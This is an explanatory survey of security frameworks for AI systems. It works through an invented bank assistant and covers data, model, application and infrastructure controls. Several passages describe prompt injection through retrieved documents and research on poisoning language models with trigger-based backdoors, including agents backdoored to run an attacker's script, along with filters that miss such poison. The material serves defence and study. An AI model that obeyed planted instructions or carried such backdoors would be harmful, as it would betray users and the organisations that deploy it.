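# Security frameworks for AI systems: controls on data, models, applications and infrastructure

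## AI systems, their lifecycle and what a security control is

Security frameworks for AI systems are published documents that set out the safeguards such systems need. Organisations use them to protect the systems they build or buy, and to find gaps in that protection. Companies such as Google and public bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write them, and several group safeguards by the part of the system they protect: data, model, application or infrastructure. An AI system here means a model together with the data, software, hardware and interfaces that people need to build and use it. The model is software whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which a computer has adjusted by working through examples. Much of the rest of the system, such as databases, web servers and user accounts, is ordinary computing, and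 attackers break into it with the same methods they use on other computer systems.

The example from here on is an invented bank's customer-service assistant. Customers type questions into a chat window on the bank's website. A model provider trained the model that answers them and runs it on its own machines. The bank, a model consumer, sends each question over the network and receives an answer. Before sending the question, the bank's software searches internal documents, such as fee schedules and complaint procedures, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can also issue refunds, because the bank's software carries out a refund request when the model's output contains one in the right form. That makes the assistant an agent, an AI application that can call tools and take actions for a user.

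### From collected data to a working assistant

The lifecycle of this system begins long before the bank is involved. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a page of the company's Secure AI Framework, starts with the sources from which a developer gathers data, such as databases, web pages, sensors and other organisations' interfaces. To turn this raw material into training data, the developer cleans it, labels some of it, removes duplicates and errors, and may add synthetic examples. A thief might want the training data for the personal records in it, or because a company spent years collecting it. An attacker might instead alter it to change the model's behaviour, which is called data poisoning. This may not require a break-in, because developers of large models take much of their data from the public internet. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*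 that attackers can reach that data at its source.

Training needs model code, which defines the model's structure, and framework code, which carries out the computations both during training and whenever the model later produces an answer. Language models are usually trained first on a vast collection of text and then, in a shorter round called fine-tuning, on selected examples and human judgements, partly to suppress outputs the developer does not want. Because the first round is so expensive, many organisations only fine-tune an existing model. Developers test the model at each saved checkpoint and again at the end. An attacker who can change the training code, or a third-party library it relies on, can change the resulting model. Vassilev and colleagues mention even the random number generator as a possible target. The tests should be protected too, because someone who tampered with them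 might get a bad model approved.

According to Google, developers store training data and models separately. Each checkpoint stays in local storage until the next one overwrites it, and the finished model often goes to a model hub, a central repository from which others download it. The finished file is probably the most valuable single target in the lifecycle. An attacker who copies it gets the product of all the data and computation without paying for either, and can study it to make further attacks easier to devise. Replacing the file changes the behaviour of every application that loads the replacement.

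Serving means putting the model on machines that accept requests. A developer can instead publish the weights, which lets anyone modify a copy. Hosting keeps the weights out of users' hands, but an attacker can still use queries to infer facts about the training data or the model, or to tie up the servers with requests that need unusually large amounts of computation. Our bank rents access to a model, so it has no weights to guard. If it downloaded a model and ran it in its own data centre, it would face the same storage and serving risks as a model's creator, as Google notes.

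When the assistant is in use, its model receives the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and the retrieved documents together. An attacker may want to steal any of these, or the conversations themselves. An attacker can also hide an instruction in a retrieved document in the hope that the model follows it, which is a form of prompt injection. The model's output also needs monitoring, because the bank's software acts on it. According to Google's page, every connection from a model to another system raises the potential damage of a successful attack. An attack on an assistant that can only talk may embarrass the bank, but if the assistant can issue refunds, the attack may also cost the bank money.

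### Data and weights in the role of code

In ordinary software, a rule that sends refund requests over £50 to an employee is a line in a program. A programmer wrote the line, a colleague can read it, and to defeat it an attacker has to change the program or find a way round the rule.

A model's answers depend on its data as well as its code. If *f* is the model's code, *x* the input and θ the weights, the answer is *f*(*x*, θ). The weights come from applying a training procedure *T* to data *D*, so θ = *T*(*D*). An attacker can therefore change the model's answer to a given input without altering *f* or *T*, either by changing *D* before training or by changing θ afterwards. This is what Google means when it writes that data takes on part of the role that code used to play. Google describes a model as a pairing of code and weights, and says that attacks on the weights could be as damaging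 as attacks on the code of a traditional program.

Model weights are harder to check for tampering than code. A reviewer can read an altered line of code and see what it does, but can't tell what an altered weight does by looking at it, because it is one number among a great many. Software distributors also publish a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so that users can tell whether someone has swapped the file on its way to them. A checksum can reveal tampering with weights too, but only if the tampering happened after the developer computed it. If the training data was already poisoned, the developer will have computed the checksum from corrupted weights, and the check will pass.

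In language models, the input *x* can also act as code. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text from a web form as if it were a command. In the bank's case, the model may treat a sentence in a complaint procedure as an order, although a human would read it as information.

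### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long described what they protect in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means that information and systems stay free of unauthorised change. Availability means that users get timely and reliable access to a service.

Specialists in attacks on machine learning adjust these ideas. They tend to say "privacy" where other security people say "confidentiality", and they use it to cover secrets about the model, such as its weights, as well as personal data. They also define integrity more broadly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker violates a system's integrity by making it perform badly at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. For example, a customer could talk the assistant into a refund they aren't owed without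 changing the weights, code or documents, so a check on those files would find nothing wrong.

For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as another attacker objective. The attacker tries to get past restrictions that the owner placed on the system, for instance to obtain harmful instructions. The older properties don't describe this well. A person who uses the bank's assistant to write a convincing scam email hasn't taken any secrets from the bank or delayed other customers, and the email may be well written.

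### Families of attack, and a change of name

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of its new taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, continues the series that includes the 2025 document by Vassilev and colleagues. It concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them (NIST, 2026). Comments are open until 18 December 2026, so details may change. The draft's keywords, like those of the 2025 edition, include data poisoning, evasion, privacy breach and abuse. The short descriptions below follow the 2025 text, which also covers the last three families in the list.

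- Data poisoning: the attacker inserts or modifies examples in the training data.
- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a vision system takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
- Privacy breach: the attacker extracts restricted information about the training data, the model or material to which the model has access.
- Abuse: the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on use; the nearest category in the 2025 edition is "misuse enablement".
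- Model poisoning: the attacker changes the model's parameters or slips malicious code into a model that others will use.
- Prompt injection: the attacker places instructions in the model's input, directly or through a document or web page that the system reads.
- Energy-latency attack: the attacker sends queries that consume so much computation that the service slows for everyone.

The families overlap because some are named for a method and others for an aim. An attacker can use prompt injection, for example, to breach privacy or to obtain a false refund. The families also do not cover every attack on an AI system. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. Their taxonomy therefore has no entry for a stolen administrator password, although one could give an intruder the bank's documents, system prompt and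 refund tool at once. A framework for the whole system has to cover both conventional attacks and those specific to AI.

The draft uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition used "AI systems" because of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). As the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order directs US executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications and other non-statutory documents from then on. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. SI therefore includes systems as simple as a spam filter,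 and does not have the older meaning of a machine far more able than any person. The definition could change, because the order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory one.

For now, both vocabularies are in use, sometimes on the same page. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. The sections below use "AI", as do the statutes and most of the frameworks they discuss.

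### Risk, control and capability

Vassilev and colleagues define risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. The simplest calculation multiplies the event's probability by the loss it would cause. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a successful refund fraud through its assistant at one in ten per year, and the likely loss at £200,000. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. A daily limit on the assistant's total refunds might hold the loss from one such fraud to £30,000, which would reduce the expected loss to £3,000 a year. Requiring customers to log in first would lower the probability instead. A real bank would have trouble estimating that probability, because attackers keep changing their methods. The organisation decides how much of the remaining risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend a level, because they think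 it depends too much on context.

A control is a specific safeguard that lowers a risk, such as the refund ceiling or the login rule. Controls rarely remove a risk, and guarantees are especially hard to give for AI systems. Some cryptographic methods come with a mathematical proof of security under stated conditions. As Vassilev and colleagues observe, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and research has shown limits on how well several popular defences can ever work. Engineers adopt many defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack technique may defeat them. Using more than one control against the same attack therefore makes sense. If a filter misses a planted instruction, the refund ceiling still limits what the instruction can achieve.

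A capability is an organisation's standing ability to achieve a security outcome, and it consists of people, process and technology. It is larger than a control and lasts longer. To respond to incidents, for example, the bank needs logs of what the assistant did, a switch that turns refunds off, staff who know when they may use it, and a rehearsed procedure. The logs and the switch are controls that an engineer can install in an afternoon, but the bank may still be unable to respond to an incident if nobody reads the logs at night. NIST's taxonomy instead uses "capabilities" for the means available to an attacker, such as control over training data or the ability to send queries. Many controls work by taking away one of those means.

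Controls also differ by layer, which is the part of the system they protect, and by lifecycle stage, which is the period in which they apply, such as design, development, deployment or operation. For example, access control on training data limits who may read or change the dataset. It belongs to the data layer, and it must apply while the developer collects and cleans the data, throughout training, and for as long as anyone keeps a copy afterwards. If a team stopped enforcing it after collection, the dataset would be unprotected during the months when most people handle it.

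Just as often, one stage needs controls in every layer. While the bank's assistant is in operation, restricting who can edit the documents it retrieves is a data control. Google's map places filters on the model's inputs and outputs in the model layer. The refund ceiling is an application control, and securing the provider's servers is an infrastructure control.

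## How published frameworks divide an AI system into layers

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023, as a public version of the framework it uses to protect its own AI systems, according to Google's *Why SAIF?*. SAIF includes a risk map, a diagram that links the components of an AI system to the risks that arise there and the controls that reduce them. Google explains the map's divisions by what AI adds to ordinary software. Developers already had code, infrastructure and applications to protect, and now they also have data, training and a model. The map has 12 components in four groups:

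- Data: the data sources, the filtering and processing of what comes from them, and the finished training data.
- Infrastructure: model and framework code; training, tuning and evaluation; storage for data and models; and model serving.
- Model: the model itself, input handling and output handling. The two handling components are filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out.
- Application: the application that people use, and the services or further models that it calls to complete a task. Google labels these services "Agent", a word it also uses for the application that calls them.

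The infrastructure group includes model training and performance testing as well as servers and storage, so it is wider than its name suggests.

### Fifteen risks and three markings

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour of the diagram, marks three places for each of 15 risks. "Introduced" means the components where people, processes or systems could bring the risk in. "Exposed" means the components where someone could notice the risk or run into it, and "mitigated" means those where an organisation can do something about it. Sorted roughly by where they enter, the risks are these:

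- Data and its handling: data poisoning, unauthorised training data (the developer has no permission to use it for that model) and excessive data handling (an organisation collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow).
- Code, storage and serving: model source tampering (an attacker alters the model's code, dependencies or weights), model exfiltration (a thief copies the model) and model deployment tampering (an attacker alters the software that puts the model into service).
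- The nature of the model: prompt injection, model evasion, insecure model output (nobody checks the output properly before it reaches users or other software), sensitive data disclosure (the model reveals private data) and inferred sensitive data (the model works out private facts that were not in its training data).
- The application: denial of ML service, model reverse engineering (an attacker clones a model by studying its answers), insecure integrated component (a flaw in a connected plug-in or library) and rogue actions (an agent does something nobody intended).

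Suppose an attacker wants the bank's assistant to give false advice about one savings account. The attacker edits public web pages that mention the account, and the model provider later collects those pages as training data. The map marks the data sources as the entry point for this data poisoning. Google also lists later entry points, because someone could alter the data during processing, storage or training.

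The provider's staff might notice the strange pages while filtering the data, or catch the false answers while evaluating the model. But Google's *Risks* warns that an attacker can use poisoned data to build a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until some condition triggers it. If the trigger is a mention of the savings account, a test that never mentions it would find nothing, and a customer of the bank might be the first to discover the problem.

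Mitigation has to come much earlier. Google recommends cleaning the training data, restricting access to it and protecting its integrity, and names only model creators as able to mitigate this risk. The bank may therefore be the first to see the damage, although it could not have cleaned the data. It could still test the model before adopting it. Google's *Controls* lists such testing under assurance. Google keeps assurance and governance controls outside the four groups because they apply to every risk and every stage of development.

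### What CoSAI did with the map

Google has since given the data behind the map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project in which companies develop shared security guidance. OASIS Open, the standards consortium that hosts the project, announced the donation on 16 September 2025, as CoSAI reported in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). Google still has a say in the map's future because one of its employees co-chairs CoSAI's governing board with someone from Cisco. People from IBM and Anthropic chair the technical committee.

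CoSAI keeps its version, the CoSAI Risk Map, in a public GitHub repository called secure-ai-tooling. Google's website presents the map as pages to read, while CoSAI stores the components, risks, controls and roles in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. Each control's entry lists the risks the control addresses and the components it applies to. When a contributor changes an entry, scripts redraw the diagrams and check that the references still match. A bank could load the files into its own software that lists the relevant controls whenever a team adds a component, such as a refund tool.

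In October 2025 CoSAI also replaced the map's single box for agents and plug-ins with a set of agent components. Google's *Focus on Agents* divides agents similarly, and Curry and Beanish, in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, call Google's extension SAIF 2.0. The bank's assistant has all the main components. One gathers the customer's message and the system prompt, and has to keep trusted commands separate from untrusted text. The reasoning core, usually a model, plans what to do, such as looking up the complaint procedure and then requesting a refund. Orchestration covers the resources the core uses, namely memory, tools and retrieved documents. The software then formats the output for display, and a flaw in this step can let malicious content run in the customer's browser or send data to an attacker.

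The list of risks changed more slowly than the list of components. A design note from 5 November 2025, in which CoSAI (2025) explains how it filled in the map's new fields, lists the same 15 risks as SAIF. The map already had a component for retrieved documents, but CoSAI acknowledges in the note that it did not yet cover "vector and embedding weaknesses", meaning flaws in the numerical indexes that many retrieval systems search to find such documents. The security non-profit OWASP already had an entry for these weaknesses in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications.

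The new fields record when a risk matters, what harm it does and how much access an attacker needs at minimum. There are eight possible lifecycle stages, ten types of impact and nine levels of access. CoSAI's examples include these two risks:

| Field | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | Data preparation, model training, maintenance | Runtime |
| Impact | Integrity, reliability, safety | Integrity, confidentiality, safety |
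| Attacker access | Supply chain, privileged user, service provider | External, API, ordinary user |

Maintenance appears under data poisoning because retraining a model gives an attacker another chance. The access field is probably the most useful of the three to a team with little time. The bank could start with the risks that anyone typing into its chat window could exploit, and leave for later those that require access to the provider's supply chain. CoSAI describes its entries as a best effort, and they are not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the same note, CoSAI adds the evaluation stage to prompt injection because teams should test for it before release.

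CoSAI doesn't show supply-chain attacks separately because they can affect nearly every stage. It covers them in a separate paper, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

### Other schemes

Policymakers had long described AI as a triad of algorithms, computing power and data. In *The AI Tech Stack*, a 2025 primer from the Paladin Global Institute, Walden and Lynch consider this triad too simple for deployed systems. They keep its three elements as the model, infrastructure and data layers, and add application and governance layers. They also stress that problems in one layer can spread to others. For example, a poisoned dataset corrupts a model, which then malfunctions in an application.

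IBM's framework has five areas, which Reed lists in *Generative AI security requires a solid framework* as data, model, usage, infrastructure and governance. The framework has no application layer. "Usage" covers what happens while a model is live, so it is closer to a lifecycle stage than to a part of the system.

*Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), a report for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses "layer" in a different sense, to mean a body of security practice. The bottom layer is the general cybersecurity that any computing environment needs. The middle layer adds practices specific to AI, and the top layer adds those specific to a sector, such as energy or health. The bank needs all three for its document store: ordinary access control, some defence against planted instructions, and whatever its financial regulator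 requires. Polemi and Praça chose this arrangement because they see AI security as an addition to existing security work.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* divides its guidance into four chronological stages and shows which of 15 families of controls belong to each. Eleven families appear in all four stages. RAND repeats them on purpose, because the same safeguard may need different tools or settings as a project progresses. The stage therefore affects how a team applies a control more often than whether the team applies it. One exception is runtime monitoring, which begins only at deployment.

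| Source | What the divisions are | Divisions | Place of governance and other general work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Parts of the system | Data, infrastructure, model, application | Outside the four groups |
| Walden and Lynch | Parts of the system and the rules around them | Data, model, infrastructure, application, governance | A layer that surrounds the others |
| Reed, on IBM's framework | A mixture of parts and activities | Data, model, usage, infrastructure, governance | One of the five areas |
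| Polemi and Praça | Bodies of practice, from general to specific | Cybersecurity foundations, AI-specific practice, sector-specific practice | Security management sits in the foundations |
| RAND | Periods in the lifecycle | Design, develop, deploy, operate | Incident response and change management recur in all four stages |

These differences matter when organisations exchange documents. If the bank's contract requires "controls at every layer", a supplier who follows SAIF will describe data, infrastructure, model and application. A supplier who follows the ENISA report could meet the same requirement with a general security certificate, some AI-specific measures and a list of financial regulations, without mentioning the model's storage.

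### Layers, functions, stages and threats

No scheme has displaced the others, and Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) think that none should. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compares three ways to organise protection for the most capable AI models. A functional framework sorts the activities that an organisation must perform, such as governance or monitoring. A lifecycle framework sorts them by phase of development and use. A threat-based framework catalogues attackers' methods.

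Each approach has a weakness that another can make up for. Functional categories help an organisation detect and respond even to attacks that nobody predicted, but they make it hard to decide what to do first or to tell which threats are covered. Lifecycle frameworks encourage developers to deal with security early, when changes are cheaper, but can leave out work that belongs to no particular phase. A threat catalogue prepares an organisation for known techniques, but it covers only intentional harm.

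CoSAI's design note gives some evidence of that last limitation. CoSAI tried to match its 15 risks to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. At least four had no direct counterpart, including unauthorised training data and excessive data handling. CoSAI says this is because these risks concern policy and compliance rather than attacks. If the bank planned its security from ATLAS alone, it might defend well against attacks but still break the law by keeping customers' conversations for too long.

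Ee and colleagues give three reasons why this variety is healthy in cybersecurity and in AI: the systems keep changing, researchers keep finding new kinds of weakness, and determined adversaries look for whatever the defenders have missed. Change is a problem for layered maps in particular. Ee and colleagues observe that defences built around a particular architecture tend to become outdated. For example, companies once relied on defending the perimeter of their networks, and had to rethink that when staff began working from home and data moved to the cloud. SAIF's map also depends on an architecture, and by October 2025 its single box for agents and plug-ins was no longer enough. The function "respond to incidents" needed no such revision, but the bank could not have learned from a functional framework that its assistant now had a memory to protect.

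Ee and colleagues applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found that the commitments could include more on governance, reviews before release, and monitoring and incident response afterwards. This shows that a second way of sorting can reveal omissions, but Ee and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that use several frameworks suffer fewer breaches. They advise starting with a functional framework, mainly because it was the most developed of the three in 2023.

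Their paper also uses "layer" in another sense. It recommends defence in depth, in which a layer is one of several controls against the same attack. These controls should be independent, unlike the power supplies at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. An organisation can have a control in each of the four SAIF groups and still lack defence in depth, because the controls may protect different components. For example, encrypted storage does not stop a planted instruction that gets past an input filter.

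### Disputed boundaries

People who agree on the four layers of data, model, application and infrastructure still disagree about what belongs in each. Google puts input and output filters in the model group, which is open to question because the bank's own software might run the input filter before it sends anything to the provider. Google itself is not entirely consistent about this. In its tour of the map, it says that organisations mitigate denial of service "at the application level" and gives input filtering as one method, but its list of controls links input filtering only to prompt injection. A team that looked up denial of service in that list would find access management and could overlook the filter.

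CoSAI has moved the basic filters to the application group and added one pair of filters around orchestration and another for agents. The added filters may matter more than the move, because a filter on the chat window checks what customers type but not an instruction hidden in a complaint procedure that the assistant retrieves. If the bank records "input filtering" as a single item, it may not notice that one of its two inputs is unfiltered.

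Frameworks place model weights in different layers depending on whether they classify theft by what is stolen or by how the thief gets in. Google puts weight storage under infrastructure and traces model theft to weak storage or serving systems. Walden and Lynch list model theft under the model layer, though they also mention that weak infrastructure controls can lead to it. CoSAI kept storage and serving in infrastructure to group related components, but it considers placing serving after the model a valid alternative because that would better show the order of operations.

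The frameworks also place other components and risks in different layers. SAIF puts training and framework code under infrastructure, while CoSAI's component list puts it under the model. Reed discusses plug-ins with excessive permissions under the model, whereas Google treats permissions as an application matter. Google treats prompt injection as a weakness of the model, Walden and Lynch treat it as an application risk, and IBM treats it as something to monitor during usage.

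Retrieved documents are perhaps the hardest case. Most people would call them data, but CoSAI's Risk Map places them in orchestration, within the model group. Google also puts them in orchestration and names data poisoning as their main security risk. However, Google's general definition of data poisoning covers only data used in training or retraining, and Google names model creators as the only ones who can mitigate the risk. A clerk at the bank who reads this might conclude that data poisoning is the provider's problem, but the provider has no control over who edits the bank's fee schedules. If any employee can change them, the assistant may soon quote false fees without anyone having broken into the bank's systems.

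Two teams could read the framework correctly and still have a similar misunderstanding if the bank ran a model on its own machines. The team that chose the model might assume that the storage team was guarding the weights, because storage counts as infrastructure on the map. The storage team might treat the weights like any other large file and give every engineer permission to copy them.

The bank can avoid most of this trouble by assigning owners to components instead of layers. The owner of "the model layer" could be the provider, the bank's data scientists or the programmers who wrote the filter, while "the filter on retrieved documents" is specific enough to assign to one person.

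## Controls on data

The bank's assistant depends on the provider's training data, the bank's own documents and the customers' questions, which end up in logs. *AI Data Security* (2025) gives advice on protecting all of this data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### Sources

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. When a domain's owner lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and put new content at the old address, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. The agencies call this split-view poisoning and put the cost of an effective attack at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. An inexpensive defence is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash, or secure checksum,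 of every item and for the downloader to discard anything that doesn't match.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, because it publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, twice a month. An attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot, which then preserves the false text even if a volunteer corrects the page soon afterwards. According to an analysis cited by NSA, attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. NSA advises such sites to copy their pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them.

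Neither defence suits pages that a crawler collects from the open web, which have no trusted original to hash and no editor to review changes. The agencies suggest looking for agreement between sites, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if many sites give that picture the same caption. They advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly. The bank could follow that advice when it collects its own data, but the developer of a large language model has few other sources of text on the same scale.

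An attacker may not need to own a website to poison training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that text posted through public discussion features on other people's pages can enter training data. Crawlers miss some of these pages and developers filter out others, so the paper also introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text survives.

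### From a planted document to a trigger

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An attacker can exploit this by writing documents in which a chosen phrase, the trigger, always comes before the output the attacker wants. Training on these documents adjusts the model's weights to make that output more likely after the trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to undo the association, and they keep the model's other behaviour normal. This creates a backdoor that stays hidden until someone enters the trigger.

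Researchers used to describe the strength of such attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled. That suggested that large models were safer, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. The rest, all in the two smaller sizes, had about 10 or 40. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

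The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. By comparison, the 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker might alter would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

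Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

The pretraining experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The largest model was also small compared with leading commercial systems.

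### Is the number really constant?

A more dangerous attack seems to need many more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. Their poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change. In them, a certain kind of folder path called for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to make them useful agents.

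The backdoor survived, and the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that mentioned such a path. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones. But the poisoned 0.1% amounted to about half a million documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these smaller settings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but 250 is clearly not a universal threshold. The experiments don't show whether the attack needed more documents because the command is harder to learn than gibberish or because the backdoor had to persist through more training.

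Some fine-tuning attacks don't follow the constant-number rule. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour a target, such as Catholicism, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that revealed the preference, but models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

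Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that training on the poisoned lists alone can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the number task, and that the clean lists show the task doesn't go with German, so the model links German to the name.

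NSA recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are few of them, but these results suggest that the effect depends on the attack. Adding clean data should weaken the attack that Draganov and colleagues studied. It would do little against the one in Souly's experiments, and certain kinds of clean data could make the one that Clarke and colleagues found worse. A developer can't tell whether adding clean data will help without knowing which attack it faces.

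### Filtering

Filtering, or sanitisation, removes harmful or unwanted material from training data. The agencies recommend doing it before every training or fine-tuning run, along with removing duplicates and looking for statistical outliers. They admit that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for web-scale data.

If the number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant as a corpus grows, a sample of fixed size becomes less likely to include one. If a corpus of *N* documents contains *k* poisoned ones, a random sample of *n* documents includes at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − e^(−*kn*/*N*). Suppose that the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model were split into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. An inspector who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. For a 95% chance, the inspector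 would need to read about 3.1 million, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. The inspector would also have to recognise the poisoned document and then find the other 249.

Automatic filters can check all the data, but if an attacker plants enough poisoned documents, the filters must catch nearly all of them. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter that removed 60% of 250 would have stopped it. An attacker who expected this could plant 2,500, and the filter would have to catch 96%.

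How well filters work depends heavily on the attack. According to *GradSentry* (2026), a filter that examines how each example would change the model's weights caught every poisoned example in fine-tuning tests on a Llama model. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as images with text, that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 datasets but also flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. At that rate, a developer with 260 million documents would discard about 14 million good ones to catch a few hundred bad ones.

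Other attacks are much harder to detect. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the poisoned examples resembled ordinary training examples on the right subject. Most of the filters found none of them, and the best missed more than half. Draganov and colleagues also explained their attack in full to the filtering model, and had another model rewrite every answer. Neither measure reliably stopped the attack, although similar defences had worked against more conventional poisoning. A defence's high score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attack that leaves no visible trace in any single example.

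Inspecting the finished model can still miss a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a collection of about 800 models with planted backdoors, built for testing detection methods. No method reliably found every backdoor, even though the defender knew which behaviour to look for and had access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents a model does not have.

### Training sets

An insider or intruder could still alter or steal the training set after it has been filtered. Access controls on storage are the obvious protection. Provenance records, which show where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards, help when those controls fail.

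The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. The curator signs the original data with a private key, and anyone who changes an item signs the new version. Others can use the matching public key to confirm who signed each version and that nobody has altered it since. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the database. The agencies advise using signatures that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer.

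*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, proposes using a Merkle tree to avoid signing millions of files one by one. The developer hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Any change to a file changes that final hash, so signing it covers the whole dataset. To prove that a file belongs to a dataset of a million files, the developer supplies only about 20 other hashes.

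Two other tools help when data passes between organisations. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to attach a signed record to a dataset or model and list the files that went into it. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) produces a compact fingerprint for comparing datasets without access to the data. These fingerprints indicate how similar two datasets are, whereas an ordinary hash shows only whether two files are identical. An auditor could use them to check whether a model's training set overlapped with one that later proved to be poisoned.

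A signature on a dataset, like a checksum on model weights, can't reveal poisoned data that was already there when the developer signed it. But once someone finds the poisoned data, good records show which other items came from the same source and which models were trained on them. The records can also show whether the developer had permission to use the data, which poison filters don't check.

### Differential privacy

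An attacker with access only to a model's answers can sometimes recover training examples, or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Developers can reduce the harm by leaving personal data out or by masking it (replacing it with realistic but false values). They can also use federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays in several places, so that no single party holds all of it.

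Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn about any one record. Let *M* be a randomised training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

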